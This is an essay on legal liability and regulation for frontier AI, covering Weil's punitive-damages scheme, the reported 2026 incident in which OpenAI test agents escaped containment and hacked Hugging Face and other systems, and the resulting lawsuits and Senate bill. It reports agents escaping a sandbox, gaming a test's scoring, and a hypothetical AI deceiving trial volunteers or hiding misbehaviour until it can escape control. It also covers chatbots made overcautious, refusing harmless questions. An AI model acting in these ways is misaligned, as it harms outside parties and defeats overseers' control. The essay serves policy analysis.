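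Korzekwa argues for less than his title suggests. He accepts that product-style rules may be part of a good policy, and says he is no expert on existing product-safety rules. Some of these rules apply well before sale. A drug company needs permission before it gives the first dose to a volunteer, and an American laboratory must register with the government before keeping anthrax. Few AI laws apply that early. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. California's law on frontier developers is an exception, because the largest developers' safety plans must also cover catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

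Better drafting could extend product-safety law to harms that come before sale. Unreliable tests are a harder problem, because officials need a reliable test to approve a training run as much as to approve a sale.

### When damages exceed a company's assets

Liability also gives a company too little reason to be careful when the damages it might owe exceed its assets. A court cannot make the company pay more than it owns, so a still larger accident would cost it nothing extra. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in 1986 in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

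Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer worth $500 billion trains a model that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the accident would cost $10 trillion.

- The expected loss to society is $10 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $1 billion.
- The developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million.
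- A precaution that costs $200 million and halves the risk saves society $500 million but saves the developer only $25 million.

A developer that cared only about money would leave the precaution out. Real managers have other reasons not to kill a million people, but those reasons don't come from liability law. The arithmetic also understates the problem, because after a big enough catastrophe there might be no working courts, or nobody left to sue.

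### Weil's reply: charge for the near miss

The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that if courts can't punish a company after a catastrophe, they can make it pay earlier, when the same dangerous conduct has caused a smaller injury.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes treating frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity under American law, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Developers would then be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for the resulting injuries even if they were careful. Weil thinks negligence law is too narrow because it mostly deals with familiar precautions. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers knew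 that the safeguards might fail.

Weil then adds punitive damages, which a court can award on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble recruiting volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would also make the company pay for the risk it ran, since a system that deceives people to fill a drug trial might have done something far worse.

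If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *H* the loss it would cause and *n* the number of ordinary injury cases that the same conduct is likely to produce, the extra charge in each case is

*p* × *H* ÷ *n*.

With the invented figures used earlier, *p* × *H* is $1 billion. If the conduct is likely to produce ten injury cases, the charge in each is $100 million. The developer now expects to pay the full $1 billion, and the $200 million precaution saves it $500 million, provided the courts account for the precaution when they estimate *p*.

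Weil himself states the rule as a ratio. If there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a loss up to 1,000 times the largest amount a company could insure. This gives the same answer. Ten cases and a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe make 100,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, and $10 trillion divided by 100,000 is $100 million. The scheme works only if warning shots are common:

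| Warning shots per catastrophe | Charge in each case for a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100 million |
| 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 10 | $1 trillion |

In the last row, the charge is more than the developer owns, so Shavell's problem applies again. Weil accepts this, and would consider approval before sale as a backstop if warning shots turn out to be unlikely.

### Proof, causation and the courts

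The charge depends on a probability that nobody knows. If one expert puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the charge in each of the ten cases would be $100 million by the first estimate and $1 million by the second. A jury assessing an AI catastrophe would have no records of earlier accidents to consult, as a jury assessing a chainsaw does. Courts could hear experts, as they do on other difficult technical questions, but people with some expertise, such as Christiano and the critics he disagrees with, already disagree. Weil thinks technical safety researchers should prioritize developing ways to estimate these risks.

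A claimant would still have to prove that the AI system caused the small injury, and would face the same difficulties as claimants in the chatbot suits. The court would then have to decide whether that injury and the hypothetical catastrophe share a cause. Manipulation in a clinical trial might meet that test. A wrong dose in a chatbot's answer probably wouldn't, since the system may just lack the correct information. Weil also lists harms for which nobody could sue, such as election interference. Nobody could sue a developer for publishing research that let careless competitors catch up, either.

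The most worrying system might also produce no cases. Weil writes that an AI aware of its situation could serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Until then, its developer would pay nothing, while the maker of a clumsier but less dangerous system would pay $100 million per case. A company might even pay less by training away the visible misbehaviour without fixing the underlying fault.

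American law also makes it hard to use punitive damages to charge for harm that was risked but never happened. Courts generally reserve these damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no tradition of using them this way. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. A $100 million charge for an injury worth $2 million would be 50 times the compensation. A legislature could authorize such charges, and it might avoid the constitutional limit by collecting them as a fee for dangerous conduct, but courts would have to decide whether the fee was any different from punitive damages.

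The comparison with dynamite is also open to dispute. Everyone agrees that dynamite is dangerous, and judges made its users strictly liable after it had hurt people, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance and licences

Legislators could also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect a developer's precautions and charge more if they are poor. Shavell found that this depends on how well the insurer can observe those precautions. If it can't observe them, insurance may even make the developer less careful, because somebody else will pay for accidents.

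Insurance policies also have limits. Suppose the law made the developer in the example buy $20 billion of cover. The insurer's expected payment for the catastrophe would be $20 billion ÷ 10,000, or $2 million, so the premium would reflect only a tiny part of the $1 billion expected loss. Cover for American nuclear plants is limited too. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, their operators buy insurance and contribute to a common fund, which together provide roughly $16 billion, and the operators aren't liable for more than that. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes.

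Insurance fits better with Weil's own scheme. If the policy covered the punitive charges, the insurer would expect to pay out the whole $1 billion and would set its premium accordingly. A developer that couldn't find an insurer would have to stop. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't let companies insure against punitive damages, so the legislature would have to change that rule as well.

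A licensing official can refuse permission for a dangerous experiment before anyone is hurt, however much money the company has. Weil objects that nobody knows what the licence should require. He thinks regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability could ensure the safety of frontier AI.

Shavell argued in 1984 that liability is better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that regulation is better when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Advanced AI meets all of these conditions, which is a good reason to use both. Liability would cover the many accidents that a company can pay for, and a licensing authority could concentrate on the few experiments that might cause more harm than the company could pay for.

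### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test in a supposedly isolated environment when they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. METR later concluded that the main aim of the attack seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked.

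The agents in the Hugging Face hack ran on two models, one of which was not yet available to the public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, which is misleading. The harm to Hugging Face came from an experiment and did not depend on whether anyone could buy the product.

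This is very close to what Korzekwa described in 2023. A rule that applied only when OpenAI put the model on sale would have come too late. But the incident also suggests that the law can apply during development, because two suits soon relied on statutes that don't require a sale. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued on 29 September under California's computer-access law. It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and it isn't asking for money (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit". California's own suit followed in November. Four months is fast for a state investigation, but a response that slow would be useless against an attack whose effects nobody could reverse.

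The incident also looks like Weil's near miss, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", but much of the information needed to apply his formula is missing. California's complaint, like Florida's motion, quotes OpenAI insiders who see "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control. A judge would need a numerical probability to multiply by a sum of money. The number of cases is just as uncertain. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and most of these incidents may never produce a claimant with an injury to prove. If a company's conduct harms ten outsiders and only one sues, a single charge of $100 million recovers a tenth of the expected loss.

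### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, making two claims (California Attorney General's office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

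The first is unfair competition. California forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The state lists attacks on Hugging Face, code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. In one incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

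The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community, such as storing explosives in a town. It suits harm before sale because the state doesn't have to identify a buyer or a defective product, and a court can order the company to remove the danger before it injures anyone else. California's courts have applied it fairly broadly. In 2017 an appeals court there upheld an order that three companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses. But Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids.

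To decide the nuisance claim, a court has to weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. According to IBTimes UK, the state compares the harm with the value of *unsafe* testing, a comparison that fairly clearly favors the state. OpenAI will presumably want the court to consider the value of testing in general, since developers can't find out what a model can do without tests. The state has the better argument if OpenAI could have run the same test behind stronger barriers.

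California is seeking small penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. As in Florida's suit, another way of counting could make it much higher. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, though profits from an unreleased model are hard to determine.

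Court orders would matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure test environments. The investigation has already led OpenAI to report more than 80 incidents to the state. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) points out that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, though it is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.

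No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

### A careless company or an unsolved problem?

Bonta rejects what he calls "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". He says the attack was the predictable result of a company culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for misalignment, a problem it says every major laboratory has found, CBS News reports.

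Bonta alleges that OpenAI was slow to notice the attack because it had ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before, that agents had already left the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to NPR, the company has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Existing scientific knowledge was enough to do that monitoring.

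A growth-first culture might lead a laboratory to leave agents unsupervised, but it doesn't explain why the agents attacked anyone. Explaining that requires OpenAI's account, in which training produces agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody asked for. That account also explains the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta have reported by their own systems. Bonta could answer that those companies are in the same race and have the same priorities. Nobody can test this properly, because the companies haven't published comparable counts of incidents or the number of test runs that produced them.

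The state's and OpenAI's accounts are more compatible than either side admits. The state alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. It needs this claim because an attack is foreseeable only if the company knew its models might misbehave. OpenAI's reply that every major laboratory has found the same problem helps the state prove that the danger was well known. The reply is also a weak legal defence, because American courts have held since a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios that an entire industry can be careless. Following common practice therefore doesn't settle whether a company took reasonable care.

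But the remedy depends on the main cause. If it was carelessness, a court can order OpenAI now to seal its test environments, watch its agents and stop a test when they misbehave, even if no one understands why the agents attacked. If it was a fault in training that every laboratory shares, an order against one company would not change the others, and a lasting remedy requires research into the fault and rules for the whole industry. OpenAI says it wants to help develop industry-wide standards.

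Containment seems the obvious place to start, because researchers know how to disconnect a computer but not how to train an agent that never misbehaves. It is uncertain how long containment will be enough. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's own research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. An order to monitor agents may therefore require more work from OpenAI's researchers each year.

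Both sides compare AI with cars. "Whether it's a car or a toy," Bonta said, the law forbids building or testing dangerous things without safeguards. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier compared AI safety to seat belts, traffic laws and better roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Their comparison is about a product that people already use. A carmaker's test track is a closer comparison for the July incident, where the question is who should have checked that the test was contained.

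### The Senate's liability proposals

On 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted to apply the rule "if you break it, you pay for it" to AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he took no position on whether AI could destroy humanity. He objected to companies that call their products uncontrollable and then avoid responsibility for them. This put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

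Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill by the next day, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out the terms of this AI Agent Accountability Act:

- An operator would break federal hacking law by knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss.
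- A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failed to use reasonable safeguards.
- Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to block operators and developers that commit or attempt a hacking offence.

Words such as "recklessly" and "reasonable safeguards" make this a fault-based bill, much closer to negligence than to the strict liability in Weil's dynamite example. Press coverage of the hearing nonetheless described Hawley as pushing for strict liability. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), for example, uses the phrase "strict developer liability". Under the bill, a developer that did everything experts recommend and still lost control of an agent would probably not be liable. The bill would apply well to the July incident, since OpenAI both built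 and ran the agents and knew they might be able to hack, because it was testing that ability. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

Murphy said the bill would make company heads develop AI responsibly or face prison. This partly addresses Shavell's problem, because the threat of prison doesn't weaken when the damage exceeds the company's assets. But the punishment still comes after the harm, and the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that deceived volunteers in a drug trial.

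METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that agents now do so much, so fast, that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. This is a reason to doubt that any safeguard based on human attention will be enough. Painter asked for more public information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents, and several senators supported him. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

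### Europe's abandoned directive

The EU's new product-liability directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim under it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that businesses could also have used. Under this fault-based proposal, a victim would have had to show that the company broke a duty of care, and the court could then have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and in October 2026 Europeans were debating whether to revive AI liability rules.

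Reviving the 2022 text would make it easier for a company in Hugging Face's position to sue, but it would do little about losses that no developer could pay for. In 2020, the European Parliament had asked for a stronger law that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. It also wanted to cap compensation at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million euros for property damage. Such caps make a risk easy to insure, but once an operator's liability reaches the cap, it pays nothing for further damage from the same accident.

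## Do liability and safety rules make products safer?

Proposals such as Weil's and Hawley's assume that companies build safer products when injuries cost them money. Economists have tested that assumption on cars, light aircraft, vaccines and medical devices. Safety equipment that regulators require in cars has almost certainly saved a great many lives. The effect of liability is less certain and probably varies by product. AI companies have often changed their products soon after a lawsuit, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the lawsuits caused the changes.

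### The dispute over product liability

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that product liability is worth its cost for products that sell in large numbers. Makers of these products already have reasons to be careful, because customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators monitor them, so liability should be credited only with the safety it adds beyond that. Liability is also expensive, since the two sides together spend, on average, more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches an injured person.

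Most of their evidence comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when product-liability lawsuits multiplied in the United States. If liability made products safer, accidents should have fallen faster in those years than before.

- Light aircraft: manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly in the two decades after 1970, under strict liability, than in the two decades before.
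- Cars: John Graham compared the growth of car-safety litigation with road deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found no detectable effect.
- Vaccines: suits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed the same.

These results are weaker than they look. An accident rate can't keep falling at the same pace forever, so the slower decline for aircraft may only mean that manufacturers made the easy improvements first. Polinsky and Shavell accept that reputation and regulation may matter more in these three industries than for most products.

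In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), law professors Goldberg and Zipursky argue that a few rough studies can't justify giving up a whole body of law. They consider aircraft and vaccines especially poor examples, because much of what makes a plane safe also keeps it in the air, and biology leaves a vaccine maker few alternative designs. They cite a 1983 study, based on interviews with executives of large firms, which found that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave no clear direction.

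Both sides cite Graham's case studies of five vehicle-safety problems, including the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a collision. Polinsky and Shavell emphasise that liability was never necessary, because bad publicity or regulators would eventually have led to each improvement. Goldberg and Zipursky emphasise that liability usually contributed and sometimes led to earlier improvements. Delay matters because a fault that kills 50 people a year kills 100 more if it is repaired two years later. The effects of publicity and liability are also hard to separate, because a lawsuit can uncover the facts that alarm customers and regulators.

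Polinsky and Shavell defended their position in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, but part of the disagreement is about fairness rather than accident rates. Goldberg and Zipursky think someone burned by a carelessly designed toaster should be able to hold the manufacturer responsible, whereas Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave fairness out of their calculation.

### Evidence from medical devices

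Studies of medical devices can make better comparisons, because some legal changes affected certain devices but not others. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Other suppliers of polymers and silicone feared similar lawsuits, and a growing number stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

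Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. Patenting by the suppliers of implant materials did not fall. Implants were a small part of their business, so they could leave that market without losing much. Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the harm from any injuries those devices might have caused.

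In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that take no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. So the decline came from holding distant suppliers liable for another company's product. Galasso and Luo don't claim that liability generally slows innovation. Two earlier studies, one of them their own, associated higher liability with more research or more patents.

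*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines suits against medical device makers, using data on 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. A group of suits lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to submit a new device of the type named in the suits to the FDA. Submissions recovered soon after the suits ended, and submissions of the firms' other types of device did not fall.

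Devices that firms introduced during and after the suits had fewer reports of death and injury. The firms also applied for more safety-related patents while the suits lasted. This suggests that litigation made devices safer, but Galasso and Luo had no figures on how many patients used each device, so some of the fall in reports could reflect lower sales.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the effects of the FDA relaxing its rules for some established types of medical device. For low-risk products such as ventilator tubing, the FDA moved from moderate requirements to little more than registration, and serious adverse events then fell. Rogers attributes the fall to liability, because companies could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with the FDA's requirements. The improvement was concentrated among large firms, which had more to lose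 in court than small firms that could go bankrupt. A later round of deregulation, after the defence had already gone, had no detectable effect on safety.

This is better evidence that liability can improve safety than anything in the aircraft or car studies, but it concerns mature products whose makers knew how they tended to fail. Rogers finds that relaxing the rules earlier in a device's history can increase the risk.

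### Car standards and drug approval

In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, written for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Kahane (2015) estimated how many lives car-safety equipment had saved. He started from actual deaths and calculated how many people would have died without the equipment. For example, if seat belts halve the wearer's risk of death and 100 belted passengers died, then belts saved about 100 others.

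Kahane estimates that vehicle safety equipment saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Over the same period, deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent, though better roads and changes in drivers' behaviour also contributed.

The estimate of 613,501 lives saved is based on comparing real cars with cars that have no safety equipment, not with the cars that carmakers would have built without regulation. It therefore includes lives saved by equipment that carmakers fitted before the law required it, and by improvements the law never required. Even if regulation accounts for only a quarter of the total, that is still more than 150,000 lives. Rules about equipment also depended on people using it. In Kahane's model, safety equipment saved only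 115 lives in 1960, when few people wore lap belts, and 27,621 in 2012, when 86 per cent of people wore belts.

Requiring approval before sale makes people wait for products they need, a problem that car standards mostly avoid. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to review new drugs faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew caused a loss of at most 56,000 years. The second figure is an extreme upper limit, because they attributed every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumed that none of the withdrawn drugs helped anyone.

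On these figures the faster reviews were well worth it. But Philipson and colleagues converted the gain from estimates of economic value, not from a count of patients who survived. They also compared fast approval with slow approval, not with no approval at all. In the early 1960s the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market while it was causing severe birth defects in Europe, and comparing review speeds can't measure that kind of benefit. For AI, the study mainly suggests that an understaffed licensing authority could do considerable harm through delays.

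### Changes by AI companies

Character Technologies and OpenAI have repeatedly added protections for minors around the time of a lawsuit or an official demand.

| Period | Legal or official pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies | Within a day, Character.AI announces stricter content limits for minors, a revised disclaimer and reminders of time spent |
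| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies | The same week, it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI on 26 August; the attorneys general of California and Delaware write to its board on 5 September | OpenAI announces parental controls on 2 September and introduces them on 29 September |
| September–November 2025 | More families sue Character Technologies; the Federal Trade Commission demands information about companion chatbots; California passes its companion-chatbot law | On 29 October Character.AI announces that under-18s will lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November |
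| December 2025–August 2026 | 42 attorneys general write to 13 companies; Florida sues OpenAI | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens in August |

OpenAI announced parental controls before the attorneys general sent their letter, so the letter can't have caused the announcement. The lawsuit could have, but OpenAI was also under other pressure. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* reports that the two attorneys general were also reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pointed out that this review gave OpenAI another reason to make changes. The company was also facing bad publicity, and it said it was already working with doctors on how to respond to people in distress.

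When a product changes so often, a safety announcement is also likely to follow a lawsuit by coincidence. If a company announces safety measures at random, once every six weeks on average, the chance of at least one announcement in the 30 days after any given date is about 51 per cent, whether or not someone sued on that date.

The content of a change is better evidence of its cause than its timing is. The Raines asked the court for parental controls, and OpenAI announced them a week later. Character.AI's decision on open-ended chats is also hard to explain as routine product development, because it took the main feature away from a group of loyal users. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. This suggests that outside pressure changed the product, but it doesn't separate the effect of liability from that of publicity or possible new laws.

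OpenAI's figures from October 2025 show fewer substandard answers, but they don't count injuries, so they don't establish whether the changes reduced harm. They also include improvements that the company might have made anyway.

Researchers could study the effect of Character.AI's age limit by comparing users who were just under 18 in November 2025 with users who had just turned 18, and checking which group later had more hospital visits for self-harm. Most safety changes are harder to study because a company introduces them for everyone at once, leaving no comparison group.

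### Unwanted effects

An AI company that fears being sued over one dangerous answer may make its model refuse many harmless questions. Doctors behave similarly. In 1996 Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that American states that reduced doctors' liability had 5 to 9 per cent lower hospital spending on elderly heart patients, with no substantial increase in deaths or complications. Some of the extra care had apparently protected doctors rather than patients.

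OpenAI shows some sign of this. In October 2025 Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems. But lawsuits aren't the only cause, since users were already complaining about overcautious chatbots in December 2022, almost two years before Garcia sued.

Legal pressure can also encourage companies to add warnings when they should redesign the product. A warning costs very little, while a new design may look to a jury like an admission that the old one was defective. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers advise device makers to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation. OpenAI and Character Technologies changed their products anyway while suits against them were pending. Some of those changes, such as disclaimers and break reminders, were close to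 warnings. Parental controls go further, but like the early seat belts they protect only the people who use them, and a parent has to set them up.

More seriously, companies may stop offering useful products. The implant suppliers are the clearest example, and light aircraft may be another. A 2008 study that Polinsky and Shavell cite found that strict liability increased the accident rate, because fewer people bought new planes and more flew old, dangerous ones. Teenagers who can no longer talk to Character.AI's characters might likewise move to an app with weaker protections.

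Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* adds that courts may be biased against unfamiliar risks, which would discourage new products even if they are safer than the old ones. If a chatbot prevented ten suicides and contributed to one, the family of the person who died could sue the company, while the other ten families would probably never know the chatbot had helped. This is an argument for counting the benefits in the risk-utility test, though the company would need good evidence of them.

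Strict approval rules tend to favour large firms. When the FDA moved some devices from its strictest category to a moderate one, Rogers found that the number of newcomers rose by 600 per cent, and that smaller, less experienced firms had the largest increases in innovation. According to a survey he cites, the strictest approval process cost an average of $75 million, which OpenAI could easily pay but most start-ups could not.

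A small firm with few assets has less to fear from a large judgment, but its suppliers may refuse to deal with it. Galasso and Luo expect such problems in AI, where many small companies depend on a few large suppliers. If courts held OpenAI liable for every companion app built on its models, it might stop serving those apps. A rule like the one Congress passed in 1998 could prevent this by exempting a model developer that had no part in designing the app. But the exemption should not cover faults in the model itself, such as sycophancy, because the small company can't retrain the model.

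### From cars to chatbots

Polinsky and Shavell's doubts should apply most strongly to a product with about a billion users, since any scandal makes headlines around the world. But their argument depends on customers avoiding dangerous products, and many ChatGPT users demanded the return of GPT-4o, whose flattery was part of the danger. It also depends on fairly strong regulation, which American chatbots have only begun to face.

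Polinsky and Shavell discuss another benefit of liability, that buyers can learn about a product's risk from its price. If a gadget costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average, liability raises its price to about $11, plus legal costs. This hardly works for a chatbot that most people use for free.

Their scepticism also applies only to injuries to customers. They think the case for liability is stronger when a product injures strangers, because the company doesn't lose sales as a result. The victims of the break-in at Hugging Face and the shooting at Florida State University had not chosen the product that allegedly harmed them.

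Chatbots change so quickly that the older evidence is harder to apply. The device suits lasted about seven years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed, so a verdict may concern a model that nobody has used for years. But seat belts spread only as people replaced their cars, while OpenAI can change the chatbot for every user within days. A rule could therefore reduce harm much faster than car standards did, or make the product worse just as quickly. Rogers' findings suggest some caution about relying on liability alone, because chatbots still fail in ways their makers don't expect.

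Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Kahane could use a federal record of every fatal crash since 1975 and estimates of the miles people drove. There is no such record for chatbots, and national statistics are too crude. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and the total can change by more than 1,000 from one year to the next, so nobody could tell from those figures if a new safeguard had prevented 200 deaths. Early research on product liability had the same weakness because it relied on accident totals that included many accidents no product had caused.

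Compulsory incident reports would help, but how much depends on who can read them. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept some reports of device failures in a database closed to the public. Galasso and Luo found that reports made lawsuits more likely only when they were public. California's law on frontier developers also keeps individual incident reports out of the public record. That may encourage companies to be frank with the state, but injured people and their lawyers may never learn of a fault the state already knows about.

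## Do the two responses compete, or does each need the other?

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and researchers have started to test this claim. The evidence gives little support to the idea that such talk distracts the public, but does less to rule out that it distracts institutions. Even where regulation and alignment research compete for money or time, each may need the other. For example, a family suing a chatbot's maker may need an alignment researcher's method to show that a safer design existed.

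### The distraction claim

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial against "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The House of Lords similarly said in 2024 that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

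Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, question each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One version holds that extinction talk increases hype and investment in AI, and that the hype then draws attention from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. They accept that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but are less sure that extinction talk made those executives prominent.

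### Three survey experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, plus 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

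The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
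| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. The fall of 0.42 was in the direction the distraction claim predicts and narrowly missed significance, but it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

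*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this to mean that the distraction claim is simply false, which goes too far. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between the two dangers, even if its members would each rate both 9 out of 10 in an experiment. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, whereas a legislator may hear the same message from lobbyists and advisers for years.

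People who fear catastrophe may have a tactical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigns mention jobs, relationships and mental health, and that extinction messages have not produced lasting public pressure. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in the answer.

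### Grants, laws and lobbyists

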